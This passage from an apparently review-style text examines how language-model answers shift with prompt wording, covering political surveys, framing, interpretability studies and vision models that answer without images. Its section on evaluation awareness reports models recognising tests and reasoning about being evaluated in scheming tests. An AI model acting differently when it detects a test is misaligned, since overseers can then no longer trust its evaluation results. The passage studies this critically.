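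Hypothetical framing may not preserve a prompt's meaning either. Someone who asks about an imaginary bakery isn't about to lose £20,000, so a less urgent warning may be appropriate, though leaving the warning out altogether is harder to justify. The project's scores combine weaker warnings with missing ones, and its participants say they still need to measure errors from the quality of the machine-written variations and of the judging.

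### Opinions that move with the question

Research on political opinions uses many more questions. Much of the early work gave chatbots the Political Compass Test, an online questionnaire of 62 statements. Each statement has four possible answers, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", with no neutral option. The test places people on two scales, one from economic left to right and one from libertarian to authoritarian.

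Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, first gave the Political Compass Test to ten models without telling them they had to choose an answer. Four of the ten gave no valid answers, a fifth gave only one, and the most compliant gave valid answers to 76% of the statements. In 95 of a sample of 100 invalid replies, the model stressed that it could not express an opinion. Most earlier studies had avoided such replies by instructing the model to pick an option, so they reported opinions that the models mostly didn't give without that instruction.

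The team then forced the models to choose an answer and reworded the opening question in ten ways. GPT-3.5 agreed that "sex outside marriage is usually immoral" when asked for its "thoughts", but disagreed when asked for its "view". It contradicted itself like this on 23 of the 62 statements, and a small Mistral model did on 14. Each model's overall placement moved by more than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump on the same test, but both models stayed in the left-libertarian quarter of the chart under all ten wordings.

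Changing the format had a more consistent effect. When Röttger and colleagues asked for a blog post or a speech that took a clear stance, the models' usual answer switched from agreement to disagreement on about a third of the statements and never switched the other way. Random instability would normally produce switches in both directions, so the models seem to have responded systematically to the format, perhaps because of a general tendency to disagree in open-ended writing.

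Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, found similar instability in five larger models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They took 180 survey questions that people in 15 countries had answered, and reversed the order of the options or asked for an option's number instead of its text. These changes often shifted a model's average answer by more than one standard deviation of the differences between countries (0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1). Reversing the options could therefore change which country a model appears to resemble most.

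The best-known example from Khan and colleagues concerns a claim by Mazeika and colleagues that GPT-4o values human lives differently depending on nationality. The original experiment made the model choose between two options. Khan and colleagues compared 11 countries in pairs and found uneven preferences on a four-point scale with no midpoint. When they used a five-point scale, GPT-4o chose "no preference" for every pair. They conclude that the way the question is asked largely creates such preferences.

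That claim goes a little further than the experiment supports. Adding a neutral option changes the question because it allows another answer. Someone who believes that all lives have equal value might still lean slightly one way when forced to choose, and both results would be true of that person. The same could hold for GPT-4o. The original finding needed a large qualification, that it describes what GPT-4o chooses when it may not answer that the lives are equal.

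### Are opinions less stable than facts?

None of these studies gave models factual questions for comparison. Kamal, Patwary and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent*, did, applying the same seven kinds of change to three sets of factual questions and three surveys of values and political opinions. They used models from four families (Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen) at temperature zero. Their measure of consistency for one item is

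$$C_i = \frac{\max_y n_i(y)}{N_i},$$

where $N_i$ is the number of valid variants and $n_i(y)$ is how many of them got answer $y$. If eight of ten variants get "agree", consistency is 0.8. It needs no correct answer, so it works for both kinds of question.

| Change | Factual questions | Values and opinions |
|---|---|---|
| Near-synonyms | 0.938 | 0.933 |
| Logically equivalent instruction | 0.943 | 0.928 |
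| Spelling mistakes | 0.938 | 0.917 |
| Paraphrased instruction | 0.938 | 0.888 |
| Different option labels | 0.827 | 0.771 |
| Layout | 0.873 | 0.743 |
| Option order | 0.485 | 0.328 |
| Average | 0.849 | 0.787 |

Opinions were less stable on average, but most of the difference came from changes in layout and the order of the options. The gap was negligible for near-synonyms and five points for paraphrases.

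The figures for option order are suspiciously low. Models that give the same factual answer 94% of the time when the instruction is paraphrased would need an enormous bias towards certain positions to fall to 49% when the options are shuffled. A scoring error may be a simpler explanation. Shuffling changes which option each letter stands for, so the scorer has to translate the letters back before comparing answers. Kamal and colleagues describe this step for replaced labels, but for shuffled options they mention only tracking the correct answer, which survey questions don't have. If the scorer compared raw letters, a model that always chose the same option would look inconsistent. Without the option-order row, the gap between the two kinds of question shrinks from 6.2 points to 4.6.

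Even small changes in a model's answers when questions are reworded matter more for opinions than for facts, because someone may report a single unstable answer, such as one about immigration, as a finding. In a test of 500 factual questions, one unstable answer barely changes the accuracy score.

Other work from 2026 suggests that models' broad tendencies are steadier than their individual answers. *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (2026) had models vote for or against real parliamentary motions, then rephrased the instructions. Smaller models sometimes changed their vote, while GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini rarely did. Each model's overall political position and pattern of agreement with the parties stayed the same under every phrasing. *Understanding the Impact of Linguistic Realization Choices on LLM Stance* (2026) reports that Rupprecht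 and colleagues found larger models gave steadier answers to the World Values Survey, but all of them still reacted to paraphrases and option order.

GPT-3.5's answers were unstable on the Political Compass but stable on parliamentary motions. The tests may have used different versions of the model, but their questions also differ. A motion usually proposes something specific, while the Political Compass statement "all authority should be questioned" leaves a lot to interpretation.

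### The same figure, described two ways

Some judgements have no correct answer but can still be tested strictly, by checking whether two descriptions with the same meaning get the same rating. For example, a firm that keeps 77% of its clients in a year loses 23%. No one can say exactly what score out of ten that deserves, but a model should give the same score whichever figure it is shown.

CFA Institute's *Managing LLM Bias in Investing* (2026), a report from the professional body for investment analysts, applied this idea to ten investment scenarios. The researchers sent each of nine OpenAI models 900 prompts that described identical financial information either positively or negatively. Framing had its strongest and most consistent effects on judgements of client retention and of drawdown, the fall in an investment's value from its peak. The retention figures above come from one of the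 report's tests, as EconoTimes' *CFA Study Finds Prompt Framing Alters Some AI Investment Scores* (2026) reported.

Defining framing bias in the prompt did little to reduce it. Having a person rewrite the prompt to include both the positive and the negative description worked best. A separate model that detected and rewrote one-sided prompts also helped in most cases, though not as much. A tester could rewrite prompts in the same way, but the test would then measure how the model judges balanced information, and most users will supply only one description.

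The study covers one provider and invented scenarios, so the size of the effect may not carry over to other models. Its design is still worth copying because anyone can verify that the two descriptions are equivalent, which is rarely possible with political surveys. *Framing the Narrative* (2026), which builds politically loaded assumptions into survey questions, acknowledges that this changes their meaning more than minimally, and that a model may be responding to the assumption instead of changing its position.

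In a related experiment from *When AI Knows but Still Chooses Wrong*, Zheng (2026) showed models an irrelevant image before they chose between a safe and a risky asset. Positive images raised the share of risky choices by 16.8 percentage points but hardly changed the models' stated probability that the risky asset was good. A tester who asked only for the probability would have judged these models stable.

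### When a prompt looks like a test

Wording can also reveal that a prompt is a test. Models can often tell that a question with lettered options and a marking scheme is part of an exam. Researchers call this ability to distinguish tests from ordinary use evaluation awareness. If a model behaves better when it detects a test, its honesty score may be a poor guide to how it treats users.

In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured how well 12 models could tell evaluations from real use. They collected 413 transcripts from evaluations and 333 from real use, and asked each model up to five yes-or-no questions about where each transcript came from. Each transcript's score was the share of answers pointing to an evaluation. They then calculated each model's AUROC, the chance that a random evaluation transcript scores higher than a random real one, with ties counting as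 half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, with Claude Opus 4.6 highest, and the newest model in each commercial family did best within that family.

The measurement was itself sensitive to prompts. Questions that worked well for one model could work badly for another, and using a fixed set lowered the AUROC by up to 0.08. Part of the signal came from writing style. Transcripts written by Claude Opus 4.5 scored as the most like real use with every model that Li and colleagues compared. Which model had written a transcript explained 11.25% of the variance in scores for real conversations, enough to reorder the ranking if a tester mixes sources carelessly.

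These figures measure what models can detect when asked, not whether they think about tests unprompted or act differently when they do. On unprompted thinking, Li and colleagues cite Apollo Research's finding that Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned about being evaluated in up to a third of runs in tests of scheming, and Anthropic's report that such remarks rose from 20% to 80% over the training of Claude Sonnet 4.5. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to give a verdict on a frontier model's alignment because the model so often said it suspected it was being tested.

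There is less evidence that test-like wording changes behaviour. Ahmed, Zaman and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Know They're Being Tested?*, gave GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model, the same tasks in exam-style and everyday wording. The exam style lengthened the model's reasoning by hundreds of characters, sometimes more than a thousand, and made the model less likely to reply with only the answer. Accuracy improved little or inconsistently.

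But the exam-style prompts also asked the model to show its work, while the everyday ones asked for the answer alone, so much of the difference may come from the model following those instructions. Ahmed and colleagues also fixed the random seed, so a repeated prompt returned the same reply and the study could not measure run-to-run variation. A more telling result is that the model made fewer confident errors when the prompt praised caution, and gave shorter, riskier replies when it praised competence. This is relevant to honesty because it changes how often a model admits doubt, but the effect doesn't require the model to have recognised a test.

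The better evidence comes from studies that alter a model's activations. Li and colleagues cite several in which strengthening or suppressing the internal signal for "this is a test" changed safety-relevant behaviour. Outside testers can't do that, and making prompts look more natural may not be enough. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (Singh and Chaudhary, 2026) covers models of up to about 14 billion parameters. The smaller ones recognised tests by the format of the prompt, while the larger ones often reasoned from the situation it described. If that trend continues in much larger models, removing the lettered options won't stop them from recognising an implausible scenario as a test.

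### No disposition, or one that depends on context?

These results could mean that models have no fixed values or dispositions to measure, and that a different survey would have led the model to produce a different opinion. Or a model's dispositions could be real but depend on context, in which case results should name the context. Hagendorff, Dasgupta and colleagues (2024) take roughly the second view of questionnaires in *Machine Psychology*, treating the answers as a property of a model with a particular prompt. Röttger and colleagues likewise recommend "local" claims about specific settings, and place the models they tested somewhere between a single stable character and a wide range of possible ones.

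The second reading can become too easy to apply, because any contradiction can be redescribed as sensitivity to context. Testers can check it by prediction. If a context really shifts a disposition, a tester who measures the shift on some items should be able to predict it on new ones. The direction of a change therefore matters as well as its size, as Kim and colleagues argued about instructions that favour one kind of answer.

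By that standard, the evidence is mixed. Switching from multiple choice to open-ended writing moved both models' Political Compass answers in one direction. Describing client retention positively or negatively had consistent effects across OpenAI's models. These effects seem to reflect how models behave in recognisable situations.

Swapping near-synonyms is a different case. Of the two wordings whose results were furthest apart, the one asking how the model "perceives" the statements made Mistral's result more left-wing and GPT-3.5's less so. Nobody would have predicted that, and it would be silly to report that Mistral holds more left-wing views when someone uses the word "perceives". The ARENA results, with their scattered effects, mostly belong in this category too.

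The context-dependent reading seems right for differences that a tester can name and reproduce, such as format, stakes or who appears to be asking. For the reader, the remaining variation between equivalent wordings is measurement error, and testers should report it as a spread around the result. If that spread is wider than the claimed difference, as it was for the distance between two presidential candidates, the test does not support the claim. Broader claims can still hold, such as the finding that both models stayed left-libertarian throughout.

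Some newer tests probe a model's position on the same item in several ways. *Whose Side Are You On?* (2026) asks the model five direct questions about each social media post by a politician, then has it write a reply and a comment, which shows whether a position it states also appears in what it writes.

Averaging over contexts would be most misleading in cases of evaluation awareness. A model that is honest on 95% of test-like prompts and 65% of natural ones would average 80% on an even mixture, which matches its behaviour in neither setting. The desired reply is also clear here without an answer key, since a person who asks for an honest opinion should get one whether or not the reply is being graded.

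## Studies of model internals: why answers move

Researchers with access to a model's weights can look directly for the causes of prompt sensitivity. They can read its internal values as it processes two versions of a question, then overwrite some of those values to see which ones affect the answer.

A language model represents each token of a prompt as a long list of numbers called a hidden state. It updates these states layer by layer, and an operation called attention carries information from earlier tokens to later ones. The last token's final state determines the probabilities for the next token. Rewording a prompt changes its tokens and therefore its hidden states, and the model's design does not guarantee that the final states will match those of the original prompt. Whether the answer changes depends on how much the probabilities shift and how close those of the leading options were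 originally.

### Following one reworded question

Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models*, asked a small medical model, MedGemma-4B, yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays. They measured the margin between the two answers:

$$m = \log p(\text{Yes}) - \log p(\text{No}).$$

The answer flips when the margin $m$ changes sign. Across 158 questions, rewording moved the margin by 1.63 on average and flipped 14.6% of the answers. A shift of that size would cut a 60% chance of "Yes" to 23%, but a 99% chance only to 95%, so most flips should occur where the choice was already close. Outside testers can find many of these close choices by repeating the same prompt and checking whether the answer varies.

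Some flips start from a much larger margin. For the question "Is there pleural effusion?" (fluid around the lungs), the margin was 8.75, which makes "Yes" about 6,000 times as likely as "No". For "Is pleural fluid present?" it was −0.625, a slight preference for "No". To look for the cause, Sadanandan and Behzadan used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a hidden state into many separate features. One feature in layer 17 jumped from 0 to 268 between the two wordings. They then used activation patching, which replaces part of a model's internal state and lets the computation continue. When they removed the feature's difference from the second run, the margin rose to 2.0 and the answer went back to "Yes".

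The patch recovered 28% of the shift, compared with an average of 8% for ten randomly chosen features, so the feature had some influence. It is less clear what the feature represents. Sadanandan and Behzadan think it separates questions about whether a condition is present from questions about ruling it out, but both pleural questions ask about presence. They describe the work as a case study, and the causal evidence comes from this one example.

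They also trained the model to treat paraphrases alike. When the training rewarded only consistency, the model learned to answer "Yes" to everything. Rewarding accuracy as well reduced flips to 4.4%, while accuracy hardly changed. Surprisingly, adjusting the early layers reduced the margin shifts more than adjusting the layers around layer 17, where they had found the feature.

### How far apart two prompts end up

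Liu and Chu propose a more general explanation in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*. They treat the part of the model above a given layer as a function of the hidden state $h$. Suppose two equivalent prompts produce states $h_0$ and $h_1$, with $\Delta h = h_1 - h_0$. A first-order Taylor expansion, which approximates the function by a straight line near $h_0$, gives

$$\log \pi(y\mid h_1) - \log \pi(y\mid h_0) \approx \nabla_h \log \pi(y\mid h_0)^{\top}\Delta h.$$

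Here $\pi(y\mid h)$ is the probability of the next token $y$, usually the letter of the correct answer. The gradient $\nabla_h$ measures how quickly its logarithm changes as the hidden state changes. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then limits the size of the difference:

$$|\Delta \log \pi(y\mid h)| \le \lVert\nabla_h \log \pi(y\mid h_0)\rVert \cdot \lVert\Delta h\rVert.$$

If either factor on the right is tiny, the two prompts must give nearly the same probability. Liu and Chu measured both factors in 11 models with up to 4 billion parameters, using 12 templates. In Llama-3.2-3B, the distance $\lVert\Delta h\rVert$ grew from almost zero in the early layers to about 70 in the late ones. The gradient shrank, but not enough to stop the upper bound from rising. In an image classifier they trained for comparison, the representations of pictures in the same class mostly moved closer together until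 the last stage. Liu and Chu conclude that language models disperse prompts with the same meaning instead of clustering them, and that this explains prompt sensitivity.

The bound alone can't support that conclusion, because a high upper bound allows a large change but doesn't mean one occurs. The change reaches the bound only if $\Delta h$ points exactly along the gradient. In a space with 3,000 dimensions, a shift of the same size in a random direction would typically have about 1/55 of the maximum effect. The straight-line approximation is also reliable only for small shifts, and Liu and Chu acknowledge that it may introduce errors.

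The comparison with the image classifier is uneven too. Liu and Chu scaled the classifier's vectors to length 1, so no two could be more than 2 apart. A distance of 70 means they didn't scale the language models' hidden states, which often get longer from layer to layer. This growth may account for some of the apparent dispersal.

Other evidence suggests that paraphrases can have similar effects inside a model. *Decomposing how prompting steers behavior* (2026) examined how internal states change when a prompt asks about a different attribute, such as the style of a picture. In most layers, mathematical descriptions of this change that were fitted on paraphrases also worked for the original wording. That experiment covered two models, with three paraphrases for each.

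Liu and Chu tested their explanation more directly by copying the hidden state from one prompt into the run of another. In Qwen1.5-4B, the average difference in log probability was 2.49, a factor of about 12. Copying the state a quarter of the way through the model reduced the difference to 1.66, and copying it three-quarters of the way through reduced it to 0.73, a factor of about two. All 11 models showed the same pattern. This confirms that hidden states carry the effect of wording, which is expected because a model computes its output from those states. The experiment doesn't show that the distance between states matters more than the direction of the difference.

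Huang, Padó and Weeber ran a similar test on political opinions in *Understanding the Impact of Linguistic Realization Choices on LLM Stance*. They changed only the grammar of policy statements, for instance by making a sentence passive. In two Gemma models, these rewrites typically moved answers by 0.5 to 1.2 points on a seven-point scale, while repeated sampling moved them by roughly 0.2 to 0.4. Patching the last token's state in the middle and late layers restored the original answer most effectively. This is partly due to the models' architecture, because the last token's state in the final layer fully determines the next-token probabilities.

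A model can give a wrong answer even when it has worked out the right one. In *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* (2026), Llama-3.2-3B was given a counting task, whose correct answer was 10, under five wordings of the instruction. The model answered 10 under two wordings, 8 under two others and 14 under the original. Yet under the original wording, the state entering a late layer pointed to 10, as it did under one of the wordings that produced the correct answer. The outputs alone would suggest that the model had failed to count under the original wording.

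### Which changes move the internal states most

Liu and Chu also compared kinds of rewording by how far each moved the hidden states. Typos usually moved them furthest, followed by errors in spacing, capitals and punctuation, and then by paraphrases. They attribute this to tokenization, because a typo can break a familiar word into unusual pieces, while a synonym leaves the other tokens intact. The order fits the *Brittlebench* results, where typos generally lowered accuracy more than paraphrases did.

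Reordering many tokens also had a larger effect than shifting a few. The paper is inconsistent on whether such misalignment matters more than replacing a token with a synonym. The main text says it does, but the appendix reports the opposite "in all cases".

Within each model family, the average bound correlated positively with scores on an existing measure of prompt sensitivity. This is weak support because each family has only two or three models, and with only two, a straight line always fits perfectly.

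Liu and Chu found that the template usually explained more of the variation in the correct letter's raw score than the question did. However, some of their templates end with "Answer:", while others end right after the options, where a bare letter is a less natural continuation. Hua and colleagues found the same problem in log-likelihood scoring. A template that ends after the options could therefore lower the scores of all four letters without changing which one scores highest.

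### Instability behind an unchanged answer

In *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for changes that don't show in the final answer. They tested 50 open models with five templates that differed only in details such as "Answers:" and "ANSWERS::". They masked the words of each question and its options in every possible combination, and recorded $v$, the log odds of the correct answer, for each.

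From these scores they calculated interactions, the effect of several words appearing together beyond the effects of the smaller groups within them. For two words $a$ and $b$, the basic formula is

$$I_{ab} = v(a,b) - v(a) - v(b) + v(\varnothing),$$

where $v(\varnothing)$ is the score with both words masked. In "He is a green hand", the words "green" and "hand" together mean a beginner, which neither suggests alone. For a group $S$ of any size, the formula becomes

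$$I_S = \sum_{S'\subseteq S} (-1)^{|S|-|S'|}\,v(S').$$

The interactions always add up to the model's score, but they would for any function, so this isn't evidence that the model works in these units. A better argument for the method is that the largest 3 to 5% of interactions alone reproduced the scores closely.

In a question about which animal does not lay eggs, changing "Answers" to "ANSWERS" hardly affected the interaction between "lay" and "eggs", but the interaction between "NOT", "lay", "eggs" and "dogs" fell from 0.52 to −0.06, and the model's answer became wrong. Across all samples where the answer changed, about half of the large interactions reversed sign and fewer than 7% stayed similar. Even when the answer stayed the same, most large interactions reversed sign, more than doubled or fell by more than half.

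An unchanged answer is therefore poor evidence that a model processed two prompts in the same way. Hidden instability may not matter to someone who cares only about the output, unless it predicts which items will fail under another wording. Qin and colleagues show that models with less stable interactions give less consistent answers, but their study compares models, not items.

Their sensitivity score averages the relative change in the large interactions:

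$$\frac{|I_S-I'_S|}{(|I_S|+|I'_S|)/2}.$$

The score runs from 0 to 2, and any change of sign counts as 2, however small. Scores ranged from 1.27 for Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct to 1.75 for Mistral-7B-v0.3.

Nearly all models fine-tuned on instructions or dialogue were less sensitive than their base versions. Larger models were generally less sensitive than smaller ones in the same series. Qwen2.5's sensitivity, for example, fell from 1.68 at 0.5 billion parameters to 1.27 at 72 billion. Adding worked examples to the prompt also reduced sensitivity, and in most models the first example reduced it most.

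The other factor is architecture. Dense models, which use all their parameters for every token, were generally less sensitive than mixture-of-experts models, which use only some. Qin and colleagues suggest that different templates send the same question through different parts of a mixture-of-experts model, but this explanation still needs testing. One exception in their results is Mixtral-8x7B, a mixture-of-experts model that had a slightly lower sensitivity score than the dense Mistral-7B, although it also uses more parameters per token.

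All four factors mainly stabilised interactions between a few words. Interactions between many words started out less stable and improved little, which Qin and colleagues take to mean that models have more trouble learning complex patterns reliably. Part of the difference may come from how interactions are calculated. The basic formula combines four scores for a two-word interaction and 256 for an eight-word interaction. If a new template shifted every score by a small independent amount, the resulting error would be eight times as large for the eight-word interaction.

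### Familiar wording and favoured positions

Models may handle wording more easily when it is common in their training data. Gonen, Iyer and colleagues (2022) found in *Demystifying Prompts in Language Models via Perplexity Estimation* that prompts with lower perplexity tended to produce better results. A prompt has low perplexity when the model assigns it a high probability.

Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Adam's Law*, tested the idea by having GPT-4o-mini rewrite maths problems in more common and rarer words. They kept only the versions that three annotators agreed had the same meaning. DeepSeek-V3 solved 71.5% of the common-word versions and 63.6% of the rare-word versions, and GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.3-70B showed similar gaps. But they estimated word frequency from public text, not from the models' training data. Rare words can also make a problem harder to follow for reasons unrelated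 to training, and the rewriting instructions asked for "more complex" words.

The evidence on training data is mixed. *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection* (2026) compared prompts with training text and found no evidence that the better paraphrases had closer matches. Familiar wording could still help, since a sentence can use common words without resembling any particular training document. In *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026), rewording ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, corrected 102 of a small model's answers and made 149 others wrong. The researchers point to answer options that had originally benefited from short, common terms such as "mutualism". This fits the familiarity explanation, but the researchers based it on reading examples, not on a controlled test.

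Position preferences could explain why reordering the options changes answers. *Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models* (2025) distinguishes a preference for a letter, such as "A", from a preference for a place in the list, such as the last. It moved the correct answer through all four positions and found that some models avoided D, but D was always last, so the test couldn't show whether they avoided the letter or the place. *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?* (2026) removed the letters in a related task where models wrote the questions. The correct answers shifted towards first place, so the preference in that task wasn't only about letters.

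*Anchored Answers* (2024) traced a preference for "A" in GPT-2, a much older model, to attention in the later layers, where the final token gave more weight to "A" than to the correct letter. *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (2024) reported that changing a single internal vector substantially reduced this preference. Newer models have different preferences, so correcting every model's score for a bias towards "A" would be a mistake.

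### Two pathways from picture to answer

In a vision-language model, wording can also change the pathway information takes from the picture to the answer. Salazar and colleagues identified two pathways. In the direct pathway, visual information moves from the image tokens straight to the last token of the prompt. In the text-mediated pathway, it moves first to the question tokens and then to the last token.

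Researchers used causal patching to find out which pathway a model was using. For example, they could ask the model the same question about two photographs, one with a mug to the left of a book and one with the mug to the right. During the run on the first photograph, they would replace the hidden states of the question's tokens with those from the second run. If the answer changes from "left" to "right", the last token was getting the mug's position from the question's tokens. If the answer stays "left", the last token was getting the position from the picture.

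Another technique, attention knockout, blocks attention from one group of tokens to another. If accuracy falls, the model relied on that connection. The table shows both kinds of result for Qwen3-VL-4B on three tasks: recognising an object, stating where one object is relative to another, and locating a single object in the picture. Each prompt included an instruction to answer in one word and listed no options.

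| Task and images | Answers following the patched question tokens | Accuracy change, direct pathway blocked | Accuracy change, image-to-question step blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition, drawings | 0% | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Recognition, photographs | 3.3% | +1.4 | −2.7 |
| Relations, drawings | 98.0% | 0.0 | −10.5 |
| Relations, photographs | 91.4% | −1.5 | −34.9 |
| Location, drawings | 0% | 0.0 | 0.0 |
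| Location, photographs | 89.9% | +3.6 | −18.3 |

The model used the direct pathway for recognition and the text-mediated one for relations. For location, it used the direct pathway on simple drawings and the text-mediated one on photographs. Salazar and colleagues suggest that in a photograph, the model may first have to find the right object among the others.

The prompt could also change the path that information took through the model. When the prompt for a recognition task listed the possible answers, information began to flow through the question's tokens. A tester comparing scores would have seen almost no sign of this change, because accuracy on drawings was 100% with or without the list, and accuracy on photographs was 100% with the list and 97.9% without.

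Paraphrases that kept the task and output format did not switch the main pathway, but they did have smaller effects. On drawings, the share of relation answers that followed the question's tokens fell from 98% to 86.5% when "Where is..." became "State the position of...".

A model's score can also change without a change in pathway. When locating objects in photographs, the model used the text-mediated pathway whether or not the options were listed, but its accuracy was 72.1% with them and 55.7% without. Part of that gap may come from scoring, because the two formats had different rules for choosing the model's answer.

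### What a model uses and what it needs

For recognition, causal patching showed that Qwen3-VL-4B was using the direct pathway. Yet blocking that pathway did not lower accuracy, because the model could get the same information through the question's tokens instead.

Salazar and colleagues confirmed that this backup was available. They replaced the picture with random noise and inserted the question tokens' states from a run with the real picture. The model still identified every object in the drawings and 81.9% of those in the photographs, so the question's tokens held enough information for recognition, even though the model normally got it from the picture.

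A pathway can thus be in use without being necessary. Earlier studies used knockouts and disagreed about which pathway vision-language models rely on, perhaps partly because knocking out one pathway can activate a backup pathway.

The same problem affects black-box tests. If accuracy collapses when a tester removes the photograph, the model needed it. If accuracy stays high, the model can answer correctly without the photograph, but may still use it when it is there. Replacing the photograph with one that has a different correct answer is closer to causal patching, because the model still receives a normal input.

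The backup worked less well in LLaVA-1.5-7B, an older model. Blocking the step from image to question cut its recognition accuracy on drawings from 100% to 24.5%, the same as its score with no image, although patching had suggested that it used the direct pathway. LLaVA also located objects through the text-mediated pathway on both drawings and photographs. InternVL3.5-4B behaved more like Qwen. The main pathway for each task was the same in Qwen models of 8 and 32 billion parameters.

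### Answers that may not come from the picture

The difference between use and need also matters for interpreting mirages, which are confident answers to questions about an image the model hasn't received. In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) asked whether something similar happens when the image is present. They had GPT-4o-mini reword each question four times and ran every version with and without its image. They labelled the reply given with the image mirage-like if the reply given without it had the same answer in similar words, and non-mirage-like if the model said without the image that it couldn't answer. Rewording alone changed the label for some questions.

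They then trained probes, simple classifiers that predict the label from a model's activations. On pairs of reworded questions about the same radiology image, a probe reading the main hidden states was right 75% of the time for Ovis2.5-2B and 72% for Qwen3-32B-VL, compared with 50% for guessing. A classifier that saw only the text of the replies was right 62% and 59% of the time, so the activations contained information that the text did not.

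Probes that compared activations with and without the image reached 97% and 96%. These results are less impressive than they look because the replies without the image largely determined the labels, and the probes' input included the activations behind those replies.

A deeper problem with the labels is that a model that gives the same answer with and without an image does not necessarily ignore the image when it has one. It may read an X-ray correctly when the X-ray is there and guess the same answer when it isn't. Ben-Levi and colleagues acknowledge that the labels are only a proxy and that the results are correlational.

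They also suspect that mirages have two causes, with models either answering from clues in the text or forming an internal representation of an image that doesn't exist. To measure the textual clues, they compared the log probability of the correct answer after the question and after only "What is the answer?". In Ovis, the question raised the log probability by an average of 1.20 for MMMU-Pro but lowered it by an average of 0.41 for the radiology set, where mirages were still common. Something other than textual clues may therefore have produced the radiology mirages, but nobody has shown that it was a representation of a nonexistent image. Testing that would require changing the suspected representation and seeing whether the answer changes.

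### How far the findings extend

Nearly all of this evidence comes from open models much smaller than the leading commercial ones. The largest model in Qin and colleagues' study has 72 billion parameters, and Liu and Chu's largest has 4 billion. Larger models were less sensitive within several families, but that trend is weak evidence about models with different designs and training.

These studies also cover a narrow range of tasks. Liu and Chu analyse the probability of a single next token, and most of their tests use multiple-choice questions. Salazar and colleagues cover three visual tasks with one-word answers. They patched only pairs of images for which the model had answered correctly, so their results don't explain its mistakes.

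A model that reasons before answering may write thousands of tokens. That reasoning could amplify a small difference caused by wording, or correct it. In the closest test here, Salazar and colleagues supplied the start of the answer, such as "The mug is located at the", and let the model finish it. The main pathways stayed the same, but the researchers had written those first words, so the test couldn't show how wording affects reasoning that the model writes itself.

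## Pathway tests: changing the input to find what an answer depended on

A tester who can't access a model's activations can still change its input. A correct answer to the mug question may come from the photograph, the wording of the question, a preference for option A, or a copy of the item in the training data. These explanations predict different answers when the input changes, and a pathway test uses those differences to tell them apart.

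The tester lists the possible sources of the answer, records what each explanation predicts, and then changes one source while keeping everything else the same. If the tester mirrors the photograph, a model that reads it should change its answer from "left" to "right", while a model that relies on the wording or on memory should still answer "left". Predictions made after seeing the result are worth much less. For example, if removing the photographs lowers accuracy by 20 points, someone who believes the model uses them will cite the drop, and someone who doubts it will cite the accuracy that remains.

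The table applies the five main designs to the mug question.

| Design | Change to the item | If the photograph decides the answer | If the text decides it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove a source | Send no photograph | A guess, or a remark that the photograph is missing | Left |
| Replace it | Send another photograph, with the mug on the right | Right | Left |
| Create a conflict | Add a caption that puts the mug on the right | Left | Right |
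| Plant a hint | Add "I think it's D" | Left | Below |
| Pair two items | Send two photographs that differ only in the mug's position | A different answer for each | The same answer for both |

Removing the photograph is the easiest and most common design. It shows whether the model can answer without the photograph, but not whether the model normally uses the photograph when it is available. It also leaves the model with an odd input, a question about a missing picture, and models differ in how they handle that.

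### Answers without pictures

Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, asked frontier models about images without attaching them or mentioning that they were missing. The first 200 questions, such as what a number plate reads, made no sense without a picture. On average, the models confidently described visual details more than 60% of the time. When asked to identify the tissue on a nonexistent slide, GPT-5 answered kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered heart muscle. When the prompt also told models to base their statements on the visual evidence, a common instruction in evaluations, most of them confidently described such details 90 to 100% of the time.

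The main experiment covered six benchmarks, three medical and three general, and four models: GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered the questions with the images or video frames and again without them, under the same prompt. The "mirage score" is the ratio of the two accuracies:

$$\text{mirage score} = \frac{a_{\text{without}}}{a_{\text{with}}}.$$

On average, the models kept 70 to 80% of their accuracy. The averages for individual benchmarks ranged from 60% to 99%, with the medical ones near the top.

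The prompts probably helped, because they named the benchmark and the multiple-choice versions required exactly one answer, so a model that detected the missing image had no good way to report it. In a separate check, naming the benchmark alone raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy without images on two of the medical sets.

To test how well a model could answer from the text alone, Asadi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a text-only model with 3 billion parameters, on 100,000 questions from ReXVQA, a large multiple-choice benchmark about chest X-rays, with the X-rays removed. On held-out questions, it beat every frontier model in the comparison. It also beat radiologists, who presumably hadn't practised on the benchmark's questions, by more than 10% on average. This is strong evidence that answers can be inferred from the benchmark's wording. It is weaker evidence about how the frontier models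 answer, because the small model was trained on questions from the same source.

The wording of the prompt also changed the results of the removal test. The team reran three of the benchmarks on GPT-5.1 without images, this time telling it that "the image has been removed for this question" and asking for its best guess. Accuracy fell on all three. On MMMU-Pro it was lower in 23 of 30 subjects, higher in five and equal in two. A tester using the second prompt would conclude that fewer questions can be answered from the text alone, although the model and the questions are the same.

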